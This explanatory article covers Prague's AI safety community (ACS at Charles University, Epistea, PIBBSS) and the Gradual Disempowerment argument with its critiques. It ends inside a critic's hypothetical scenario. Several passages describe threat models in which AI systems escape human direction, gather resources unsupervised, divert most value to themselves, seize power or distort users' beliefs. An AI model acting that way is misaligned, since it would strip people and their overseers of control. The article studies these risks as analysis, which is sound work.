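# AI safety research in Prague and Central Europe

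## The Prague organisations and how they began

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Prague has had a small AI safety community since about 2018. Its core is the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), a research group at Charles University. The community also includes Epistea, a nonprofit that manages money, premises and events; Fixed Point, a house where visitors and locals work side by side; and a summer school that brings researchers to the city for a few days of lectures. People abroad mostly know ACS for an argument about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, even if no machine ever seizes power.

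Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. The system is usually an AI model, but the Prague researchers also use the term for institutions, such as markets and ministries. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people work on alignment because they think badly aligned AI is such a risk.

Most people in the Prague cluster came to AI safety through effective altruism, the rationality community, or both. Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and it has been a main source of people and money for AI safety. The rationality community studies how to reason and decide better, and its members meet mainly on the online forum LessWrong. The two movements overlap, and both are centred in the English-speaking world, chiefly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay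 Area. The cluster's early history is largely one of people travelling between those places and Prague.

### From visiting events to standing organisations, 2018–2023

The first Human-Aligned AI Summer School took place in Prague in August 2018. One participant's account, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, describes about fifteen hours of technical talks on how to infer people's values from their behaviour, how limited information and computing power constrain rational choice, and how to stop an AI from doing needless damage on the way to its goal. At this stage Prague mostly hosted researchers from elsewhere, and the lecturers included Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

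The second AI Safety Camp took place in Prague two months later. According to *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, groups of three to five people would prepare online for seven weeks and then spend ten days together, from 4 to 14 October, producing a research paper, a long blog post or a body of code. A commenter on the summer-school account wrote that the school had lectures, coffee breaks and university backing, while the camp had long stretches of independent research and no university backing. The commenter added that many of the organisers and participants were the same people.

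A visitor who came that August for a conference on human-level AI wrote in *HLAI 2018 Field Report* that Prague was "rapidly becoming a hub for effective altruists in Europe". The visitor based this impression on the school, the coming camp and the pleasantness of the city. Prague then had events and enthusiasts, but no organisation that employed anyone to do alignment research.

Jan Kulveit played a central part in much of what followed. According to his biography (*Jan Kulveit*) from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he has a doctorate in physics from Charles University and a background in complex networks, the study of systems whose behaviour depends on how their many parts connect. He then became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied existential risk until it closed in 2024. There he worked on AI alignment and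 on macrostrategy, which asks which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-run future.

In 2019 Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea, initially an organisation for research and teaching in rationality and "epistemics", the habits and methods by which people form beliefs. That summer it ran the Epistea Summer Experiment, an experimental workshop on how groups reason. It planned a series of workshops for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them, and most of the original staff moved on to other work. In response to the pandemic, Kulveit co-founded a modelling project, Epidemic Forecasting, and advised the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and several governments, including the Czech one.

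Activity resumed quickly in 2022. Prague hosted EAGxPrague, a regional conference of the effective altruism movement. In early summer, Kulveit and the computer scientist Tomáš Gavenčiak launched ACS. That same year, Irena Kotíková, who was preparing her own projects, looked for a fiscal sponsor.

Fiscal sponsorship explains much of how the Prague organisations fit together. People who want to run a residency or pay a researcher for a year often have no legal entity, and a foundation cannot easily send a grant to an informal group. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and manages the money for them. It typically also signs the contracts, keeps the accounts and takes a share of the grant. Kotíková and Kulveit decided to revive the dormant Epistea for this purpose, as an umbrella organisation led by Kotíková, and announced it in May 2023.

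The revived Epistea shared little with the workshop organisation of 2019 except its name, one founder and the conviction that sound action on existential risk depends on clear thinking. It called itself a service organisation and ran Fixed Point, a residency programme and the Prague Fall Season, a period of concentrated visits and events which it had first tried in 2022. Its team had also organised EAGxPrague and workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality, an American body that teaches reasoning skills, so Kotíková was drawing on people with experience of bringing foreigners to Prague and housing them. Epistea offered outside projects infrastructure, know-how, staff, operations and fiscal sponsorship, and advertised its location in the European Union as an advantage.

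Epistea's finances were insecure. When it made the announcement, it had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and on overhead fees from the projects it served, so it would shrink if those projects did. Epistea conceded that the arrangement was "not ideal" and asked for a long-term funder.

### A research group inside a university institute

Small alignment organisations tend to be independent nonprofits, but the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) described itself in its launch announcement as an academic group "supported in parallel by a nonprofit". The academic group is part of the Center for Theoretical Study, a joint institution of Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences, the country's network of public research institutes.

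The Center is an unusual home for AI research. It is small, and its staff in 2022 included specialists in statistical physics, evolutionary biology, cultural anthropology, phenomenology and macroecology. According to the Center for Theoretical Study's *About CTS*, its overarching theme is the Anthropocene, many scholars' name for the present age, in which human activity reshapes the planet. The Center hosts visiting scholars, offers two-year postdoctoral stays and keeps the archive of the Czech philosopher Jan Patočka. In October 2026, according to the news on its *Thursday Seminars* page, it published a volume in which graduates of one of its courses present projects on bananas, seashells, sunscreen and the destruction around surface mines.

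The Center has an older connection with AI. Ivan M. Havel, a former director, held a doctorate from Berkeley and counted theoretical computer science, artificial intelligence and cognitive science among his interests, according to Forum 2000's *Ivan M. Havel*. He was the brother of Václav Havel, the playwright and president. Whether he had any influence on ACS is unclear, since he died in 2021, the year before the launch, and the founders did not mention him when they explained their choice.

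Their explanation was more practical. They wrote that they wanted easy access to academia's great store of brainpower and knowledge, which LessWrong readers sometimes underrate. They thought parts of academic culture were dysfunctional and other parts very good, and they expected academic critics to keep their own work honest. They also had recruitment in mind. A young researcher who spends two years at an independent alignment organisation may have little to show a hiring committee afterwards, whereas ACS could supervise master's and doctoral theses at Charles University. The nonprofit half provided the flexibility, resources and competitive pay that a Czech university institute lacks.

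The founders did not name the nonprofit in 2022. Epistea is the obvious candidate, because when it announced itself the following year it listed ACS among the projects it supported, along with the summer school and a research fellowship. It did not specify which of its services ACS used, and neither organisation set out the legal terms in its announcement. The university gives the group academic standing, colleagues and students, and Epistea helps run it. Kulveit, who leads ACS, also took part in both the founding and the revival of Epistea.

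Gavenčiak, the other member of the original core, came from computer science. He had worked on algorithms, graph theory and genomics, including at Charles University, ETH Zurich and Google's Zurich office, before becoming an independent AI alignment researcher. The first collaborators were Gavin Leech and Mihály Barasz, a former Google engineer. Kulveit, Barasz and Gavenčiak have also been on the staff of PAIR, an educational camp that Kulveit directed in 2023 and 2024 and Barasz from 2024 to 2026, with Gavenčiak as an instructor.

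Nora Ammann came from a different background, which she describes in the Foresight Institute's profile *Nora Ammann* as complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy. With two others she founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), the research fellowship that Epistea supported alongside ACS. PIBBSS looks for parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. While building up the fellowship, Ammann also worked half-time at ACS as research manager and researcher. She later gave more of her time to PIBBSS and stayed on at ACS as an affiliate.

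Kulveit explained how PIBBSS and ACS differ in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). PIBBSS fellows traditionally went elsewhere after the fellowship, though some had begun to stay longer, while ACS was meant to be an institutional home where people do research as their job. PIBBSS also covers a wider range of topics. One of its fellows worked on the use of lawsuits against AI companies, which Kulveit thought was an excellent fellowship topic but outside the scope of ACS. ACS keeps to questions where physics, mathematics, machine learning or the science of complex systems can help.

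The scientific idea behind ACS is that much alignment research starts from too simple a picture. In that picture, one human wants something and one AI should do it, and all other problems, including political ones, either resolve themselves or can be left for the first very powerful AI to solve. Kulveit expects a world in which many AI systems, people and organisations all hold some power and affect one another. If he is right, making each AI obedient to its owner leaves much of the problem unsolved. This research also suits a small group far from the big laboratories because, as Kulveit pointed out in the interview, many experiments on how AI systems interact need only paid online access to existing models.

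### ACS in its present form

The group has stayed small. In May 2024 Kulveit named four collaborators to AXRP: Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Ammann. He said they were "slightly overstretched" and had far more interesting questions than people to work on them. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, an undated Center for Theoretical Study page about the research line that ACS represents there, lists the same five people, with Kulveit as coordinator, and adds a sixth, Marek Hudík. Six is a fair indication of the group's size but not a reliable headcount, because the list covers contributors, who need not be employees (Ammann was an affiliate by 2024), and may leave out anyone whom the nonprofit side pays.

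On 23 October 2025, *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised several full-time research positions of three kinds at the group. The first was a fellowship on gradual disempowerment, for people able to reason about whole civilisations through economic modelling, theory or history. The second was for a researcher in the psychology and sociology of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, who would run experiments on how models describe themselves, how they interact with others and how ideologies spread between them. The third was for an engineer who could turn loose ideas about AI psychology into proper machine-learning experiments, including work on the internal mechanisms of models and the later stages of their training.

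The contracts ran for one or two years, at $80,000 to $300,000, and the holder could work in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The top of that range is far more than Czech universities pay researchers, which may help explain why the founders wanted a nonprofit alongside the university. The choice of cities matters more to the history of the cluster because it marks a change from 2022, when ACS pitched itself to people "who prefer an academic setting in Europe". In 2025 the group, now calling itself ACS Research, was offering posts that people could hold without living in Europe, and it mentioned academic papers mainly as a way for staff to keep a university career open as a backup. It is unclear whether anyone chose London or California, and the advertisement did not give the size of the existing team or the number of hires. A one-year contract from that round would end around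 the end of 2026, so the membership may well be changing again.

The work has also shifted towards experiments. The 2022 announcement was an invitation to conceptual research on what agents are and how they combine. By the 2024 interview, the team was splitting most of its time between mathematical theory and experiments with language models, and two of the three kinds of post in 2025 centred on such experiments. In 2024 Kulveit described the experiments partly as a way to test the theory and partly as a way to stay in touch with the technology. They are also practical for a group of this size because an experiment gives an answer within days or weeks, whereas he called the central theoretical project "a bit of a moonshot".

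ACS Research warned applicants that the job involved a lot of travel and irregular hours, and that thinking about these subjects every day is sometimes psychologically hard. It also said that the group forecasts better than typical "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, but spends little time producing forecasts for outsiders, which makes the claim hard to check. When a reader asked whether someone in one role could join discussions about another, Kulveit replied that the language-model researchers would work closely together and less closely with those studying gradual disempowerment, but that ACS was small enough for anyone to take part in whatever interested them.

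## The argument that people could lose influence to AI step by step

The fellowship that ACS advertised on gradual disempowerment takes its subject from a long paper that appeared online in January 2025, the best-known work to come out of the Prague cluster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of human influence could be permanent even if AI improves only by small steps. Only two of the six authors, Kulveit and Ammann, were already part of ACS. The others were Raymond Douglas, who has since joined the group; Deger Turan, then head of the forecasting platform Metaculus; David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal; and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

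Most writing on AI and existential risk deals with one of two dangers. People might misuse AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or an AI with goals of its own might turn on its makers once it is strong enough to win. Both involve a culprit and a decisive moment, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without either. A company replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry hands its casework to software, a lonely person starts a relationship with an AI companion, and each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. The argument concerns where such decisions lead in aggregate. In *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*, Douglas (2025) says the easiest way to illustrate the idea is to hold every other AI problem fixed and imagine how this one process would unfold. He adds that in reality it would happen alongside all the others, which is much harder to think through.

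### The six claims

The case has six steps:

1. People live among societal systems, large structures such as economies and governments that human action shapes and that in turn shape human lives. At present these systems serve people fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
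3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. In the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

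The argument depends mostly on why institutions work tolerably well for people. If economies, states and cultures serve people mainly because they cannot run without human participation, then a technology that makes participation unnecessary removes the main reason they do so. That loss matters far less if the main reason is something that would outlast the need for labour, such as constitutions or moral habits. *Gradual Disempowerment* says only that outcomes "might drift", because losing one reason to serve people does not by itself make institutions stop serving them.

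The claim that bad incentives already exist helps explain why people could lose influence, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. The claim that the systems depend on one another is more important, because otherwise a healthy state could repair a damaged economy. The final conclusion, that the loss of influence would be existential, requires two more premises: that the loss would be worldwide and permanent, and that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

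All six rest on a forecast that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including decision-making, art and companionship. Someone who expects AI to stall well short of that can accept every conditional in the list without being worried.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for the ways people deliberately steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting and regulating. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their labour and thought. For example, a mine owner who cares nothing for the miners must still keep them fed, housed and willing to return to work, even if no law requires it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because no one has ever seen a society without it.

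The two kinds of alignment are connected. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works if the boycotters have money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages. Even an election result takes effect only because officials, police officers and soldiers act on it. So if human work were needed less, much of explicit alignment would weaken too, even if no rights were abolished.

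"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that human-run systems have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, even though they depended on people. It argues that this dependence still left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs. The paper predicts that AI will remove this minimal protection.

### The economy

Firms need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend the wages, so firms make what workers want to buy. Earlier machines disturbed this circle without breaking it, because they took over particular tasks and people moved on to others. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) uses the example of a tractor, which makes a farmer more productive but takes few decisions and cannot learn a new task, whereas the farmer can. An AI that learns as broadly as a person could learn the farmer's next job as well.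 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do.)

The 2025 paper names four forces that would push firms and governments to replace people, including competitive pressure, scalability and governance gaps. Under competitive pressure, a firm that keeps human staff where AI is cheaper or better will lose business to one that does not. Scalability favors AI because a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while a trained model can run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Governance gaps arise because firms can deploy AI faster than legislators and regulators can respond.

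"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the remaining force anticipatory disinvestment. If students, employers and governments expect AI to do a job in ten years, they will put less money and effort into preparing people for it now. People then become worse at the job relative to AI, which helps make the expectation come true. Unlike the other three, this force can start before the technology is good enough, and it can do harm even if the forecast is wrong.

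A simple calculation can illustrate, but not forecast, the effects of replacing labour. The paper uses rounded figures for the United States, where labour receives about 60% of GDP (the total value of what the economy produces) and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The other assumptions are chosen to keep the sums simple. Owners of capital receive the remaining 40% of GDP. Firms pay half of that to households as dividends, interest and rent, and reinvest the rest. Households spend seven eighths of their income. The calculation leaves out existing taxes and benefits. If GDP is 100, households receive 60 in wages and 20 from capital, and they spend 70, in line with the real figure.

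| Case, with GDP fixed at 100 | Wages | Capital income paid to households | Transfers from the state | Household income | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Labour share 20%, no new tax | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Labour share 20%, state taxes half of capital income and gives it to households | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Labour share zero, no new tax | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 43.8 |

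If the labour share falls to 20% and the tax system doesn't change, consumer spending drops by a quarter. Output will then shrink unless someone else buys more. Firms could buy chips, data centres and power stations from one another, which would keep GDP up while a growing part of the economy produced things that no household had asked for. Total consumer spending would probably fall further than the table shows, because the table uses averages. A family that owns no shares or property loses two thirds of its income, and rich households usually spend a smaller share of theirs.

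The tax fully restores the totals, so households again receive 80 and spend 70. But three quarters of their income used to come from employers who needed their work, and now half of it depends on a political decision that a later government could reverse. Whether households are as secure as before depends on the state's reasons to keep paying them.

Total wages can hold steady or rise while labour's share of GDP falls, provided GDP grows enough. If the share drops from 60% to 20%, total wages stay the same if GDP triples, fall by a third if it only doubles, and rise if it more than triples. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses the term relative disempowerment for the outcome in which people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking fraction of resources. The economy then responds less and less to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably afford what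 they need, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Economic theory gives the relative version some support. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of GDP tends towards zero, while wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work. Labour's share can shrink towards zero without wages falling, provided output keeps growing, so the model does not show that people would become poor.

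Kulveit distrusts most such models, whatever they conclude, because they assume that things AI may change will stay the same. A property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and it holds because the state can and will enforce it. AI systems might come to own capital and spend money for their own purposes, and the line between capital (things people own) and labour (what people do) may blur once a machine can act and learn. The table above assumes that none of this changes. It has households collecting capital income forever, which a disempowered population might be unable to do.

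### Culture

Culture here means the beliefs, customs, stories and norms that people pass on to one another. It has been implicitly aligned because, until now, it could exist only in human minds. A creed that ruins or kills its followers tends to lose support over time. This protection is weak, and many destructive ideologies have spread widely before it took effect, but it has favored beliefs and customs that people can live with.

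AI can replace people as both the producers and the audience of culture. It can write songs, articles and arguments, choose which of them each person sees, and keep people company in place of friends or partners. Once AI systems produce text largely for other AI systems to read and act on, an idea can spread because machines pass it along easily, regardless of how it affects people. Variation and selection would be enough to produce such ideas without anyone designing them, as happens with human fashions, and would work much faster.

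Culture partly shapes what people want. Elections and markets are supposed to convey people's wishes to institutions, but they do this badly if the institutions can easily change those wishes first. Kulveit compares people among far more capable machines to a five-year-old with her parents. She has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by manipulation and often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. The law therefore protects children from certain kinds of influence, and he suggests adults may come to need similar protection. That would be hard to reconcile with the liberal assumption that adults know their own minds.

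In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, Duvenaud gave an example of how culture might change. The resources that keep one "legacy human" alive could instead run perhaps millions of simulated beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better, and people might come to think it irresponsible to spend those resources on the human. This is speculation, and it assumes that such simulations are possible and that many people would regard them as having moral standing. It shows how a change in moral opinion could deprive people of support without any economic pressure or force.

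### The state

Modern states depend on their citizens to pay taxes from their earnings, staff government offices, serve in the army and police, and mostly obey the law without being forced. A government that loses this cooperation loses much of its ability to govern, so even unelected rulers have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Officials and soldiers also have some power to block orders by refusing to carry them out.

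AI could take over each of these functions. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace income tax, software could do the work of clerks and inspectors, and machines could do much of the work of surveillance and coercion. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded mainly by AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that their citizens are represented. Rulers of some oil states have similarly used revenue that does not depend on the public's work to buy the public's compliance. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a state's source of revenue does not by itself determine whether its citizens are represented.

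Elections and rights might well survive on paper. Citizens could go on voting while AI systems drafted laws too complex for them to follow and carried out decisions that no human official had examined. AI would also give the state far more power over what people read, believe and do, which would make it harder for them to organise against the change. Most people would look to the state for help with the other two systems, so its drift away from citizens' interests would be especially harmful.

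### Why the systems may fail together

Each loss of influence has a reasonable remedy, but each remedy assumes that another system still works properly. If people lose wages, the state could redistribute income. If the state stops responding to citizens, voters and a democratic culture could correct it. If the culture is going wrong, perhaps people could buy different media or governments could regulate it.

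*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when people lose influence in the economy, culture or the state, they are likely to lose it in the other two as well. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence legislation and public opinion, and friendlier laws and attitudes then bring them more profit. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to resist. The systems' influence on each other can also help people, since a strong government can restrain firms and a public that values human work can pay extra for it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on a shared cause as well as on interdependence. The same technology reduces the need for people in all three systems at about the same time, so each becomes less able to make up for the loss of human influence in the others.

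*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions is not sufficient. Even if a bank's AI made money for the bank, a ministry's AI cleared the ministry's backlog and a broadcaster's AI held viewers' attention, all exactly as their owners wanted, people would continue to lose influence, because the loss comes from the incentives of these institutions. Most people would also not be the ones giving the orders. Powerful AI is expensive to create and will presumably serve first the companies and governments that build it, which by then may themselves depend less on human judgement. Technical alignment would still help, since AI systems that disobeyed their owners would make everything worse.

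Douglas thinks competition is only part of the argument, though many readers took it to be the whole. A world government that could suppress competition would not fully solve the problem, because politicians within it would still build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes. Societies also already contain many unplanned patterns that tend to gather influence. And some technologies, such as certain drugs, can lead people to harm themselves even when nobody gains a competitive advantage from it. He concedes that these other mechanisms are harder to describe and that the original paper did not describe them perfectly.

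### The proposed countermeasures

The paper proposes four groups of remedies and presents none of them as sufficient. The most modest is to measure how much influence people still have. Labour's share of income is an obvious indicator for the economy, but influence over culture and government is harder to measure. Douglas wrote in May 2025 that this was the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was making no effort to do it. He pointed out two problems. A government may want its citizens to have less influence, so it can't be relied on to use such figures well. And once a figure becomes an official target, people learn to improve it while neglecting what it was meant to track.

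Another group of proposals would limit the influence of AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, tax the revenue that AI generates, or restrict the assets that AI systems may own. But any firm or country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, so the pressures these rules are meant to contain also make them hard to maintain. Douglas thinks such rules are crucial in the short term and basically doomed in the long term. On this view, they would give people more time to look for a lasting solution.

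Proposals to strengthen human influence include quicker and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue and bargain faithfully for the person they represent. Douglas also wants developers to build AI that complements people, and suggests benchmarks that score a person and a model working together, so that companies compete on that too. He says they seldom do so now because tests with real users are expensive, and because it is harder to train a model to ask questions at the right moment than to train one that leaves users believing it did what they wanted.

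The most ambitious proposal is research on whole systems of people, institutions and AIs. Douglas describes the task as aligning civilisation before it becomes much more powerful and stops needing people. He thinks giving individuals more power over institutions is only half of this, because institutions also shape what individuals want, and a healthy democracy needs citizens who care about having one. He hopes for a theory that extends game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to agents made of smaller agents, a situation ACS calls hierarchical agency. His best guess is that people will have to wait for early, well-aligned AGI systems to work it out, which would itself mean handing thinking over to machines, the concern the argument began with.

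Some measures that reduce one danger make another worse. Douglas guesses that a single national AI laboratory, for example, would reduce competition between companies and therefore the risk of badly aligned AI, but could make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state. Kulveit and colleagues admit, in bold type in their summary, that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

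### What the authors have done since

In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a shortened, eleven-page version of the argument in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It had a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments, so its acceptance shows that reviewers found the case worth debating, not that they agreed with the forecast.

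Douglas and Duvenaud, who helped develop the original argument, have also studied effects on individuals with researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that severe cases were rare. It also adds a stage to the original argument. Before people have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those human–AI teams win on speed or quality while their output no longer reflects what their human members value, important work could drift away from human values even with people nominally in charge.

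The general press has covered this personal side more readily than the institutional one. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to a wide audience in October. A day later, Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) retold the story using the examples of students who let chatbots do their thinking and a hiking trip that AI had planned badly. Those worries are real, but the paper's argument would still apply to people who thought as clearly as ever but were no longer needed.

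The authors have put much of their effort into bringing other disciplines into the subject. According to Schaeffer (2025), in notes from the day titled *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised a first workshop on society after AGI, held on 14 July 2025 during ICML. Duvenaud (2025), in *Summary of Our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, reports that two of the speakers disagreed directly about states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which a stable outcome that preserves citizens' welfare exists if there are only two states. It is unclear how far this result applies to a world of nearly two hundred states. The original paper contains no formal model, so it could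 not settle a disagreement this precise.

Duvenaud left thinking that nobody had yet described a plausible course of events in which human interests survive AGI. He wrote that the best available plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more exact predictions, and he worried that a calm academic meeting would make outsiders think experts had the problem under control.

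A second workshop followed in San Diego on 3 December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI, and talks on questions such as when competition produces values that people would recognise. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, on how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people and whether any stable arrangement would protect human values that do not help anyone compete. The listed speakers included Krueger on how a pause in AGI development might work and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, on what "a typical, reasonably-good future" would look like. All three workshops took place in North America, close to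 the conferences and companies whose researchers the authors wanted to reach.

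## Objections to gradual disempowerment and the evidence so far

Many critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* grant that AI could come to do nearly all the work people do now, but dispute what would follow. Tom Davidson raised several of the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. He liked the paper's point that culture has always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint could disappear. He found most of the conclusions unconvincing as stated. Kulveit replied below the notes.

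### People could live on what they own

Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that the income would go to the human owners of capital. AI could invest the money for them, so they would not need to understand the new economy. Others who take this view compare the future population to retirees, who live on savings, investments and pensions although no employer needs their work. The law protects retirees from people who could easily rob them, and it could also protect humans from machines.

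AI systems might earn wages too, but Davidson gives two reasons why people need not lose their influence as a result. First, companies can build computing hardware quickly, so AI workers might multiply until each earned barely enough to pay for the hardware it ran on. With nothing left to spend, they would have little effect on what the economy produced. Second, if AIs did earn more than that, governments could tax the income at more than 50% and give it to people. Davidson still expects economic power to become very concentrated among the small fraction of people who own much capital.

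Kulveit replied that property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since property already depends completely on the state. One answer is that wages give people a second source of security. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. Kulveit also doubts that money collected in someone's name stays under that person's control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a real say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money, but the present king has neither power.

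Even if their property were secure, people might fail to keep their share of a fast-changing economy. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Much of it came from factories and railways, and many of the people who built up these businesses were newcomers. Investors today have a milder version of this problem, because ordinary index funds hold established companies and most people cannot invest in promising start-ups.

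People could become richer and still lose influence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI-run ventures answering to no human owner hold the other 10%. If people's holdings grow by 10% a year and the ventures' holdings grow by 30%, then after twenty years people have nearly seven times as much wealth, but their share of capital has fallen to 24%.

This calculation assumes the disputed point that someone other than people owns the fast-growing part. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were human. Aristocrats also had to rely on managers and inventors who wanted to get rich themselves, whereas the owner of a truly loyal AI would have an agent as capable as any competitor's. So the historical example is much better evidence that today's owners could lose out to other owners than that people as a whole could lose out to machines.

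In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects widespread human ownership of AIs and lasting checks and balances, and sees no good argument that AIs would collude against people. Mowshowitz replies that the risk doesn't depend on collusion. He argues that owners who make their AIs ask permission will lose to owners who give theirs a goal and let them gather resources freely, so competition will fill the economy with AIs that no one directs. He thinks the gradual disempowerment paper should have stated this as a seventh claim.

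Davidson had considered competition and thought an owner could let an AI make as much money as possible, with no supervision, and still keep the proceeds. If he is right, Mowshowitz needs a further reason why the AIs would end up with the money. For example, people might grant AIs property rights out of sympathy, or an AI might pay a willing human to hold assets for it.

Davidson also suggests that the state could make people less dependent on yearly handouts by taxing AI, using the revenue to give everyone a sum of capital, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. This would be an improvement on an annual payment, which a later government could stop, but everyone would still rely on the state to protect the accounts.

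### Power could end up with a few people, or with AI that seizes it

Davidson's central objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment reduce to two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI and power concentration. In the second, a few people control most resources and decisions. He agrees that a state that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to serve them, but he thinks the people at the top would still hold power. A few dozen people control the dominant countries and the leading AI companies, and he doesn't see why they would compete so hard that they all lost control. Cooperation is easier because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly.

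He guesses, without offering a calculation, that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, a future in which every human loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he credits Kulveit and colleagues with finding a new route to power concentration, in which the elite don't need to plot a takeover, as they do in most accounts, because they can let markets and cultural change push everyone else aside.

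In his reply, Kulveit disputed what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen to everyone if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that the danger goes away under a far more demanding definition, in which AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection.

He also disagrees about how institutions work. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves the organisation more than they direct it. An AI aligned with the United States government as an institution would therefore leave its officials rubber-stamping decisions. If the AI were instead aligned with the president personally, it would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

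His example was again the British monarchy, where officials do many things in the king's name that the king has no part in deciding. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. The exchange covered Charles I, who was executed, James II, whom his opponents drove out, and later monarchs, who saw the danger and gave up power peacefully. On this reading, the history looks more like a series of takeovers, after which the remaining rulers surrendered. On a related point, Davidson asked why office-holders would not notice that the state's AI was sidelining them and change its goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

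Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, sell AIs that do not seek power but use some resources for their own purposes. Firms and countries that rely on these AIs outcompete those that hold back. People adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, for example that an AI's wishes deserve respect or that the distant future does not matter. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value to themselves and return the rest to their owners.

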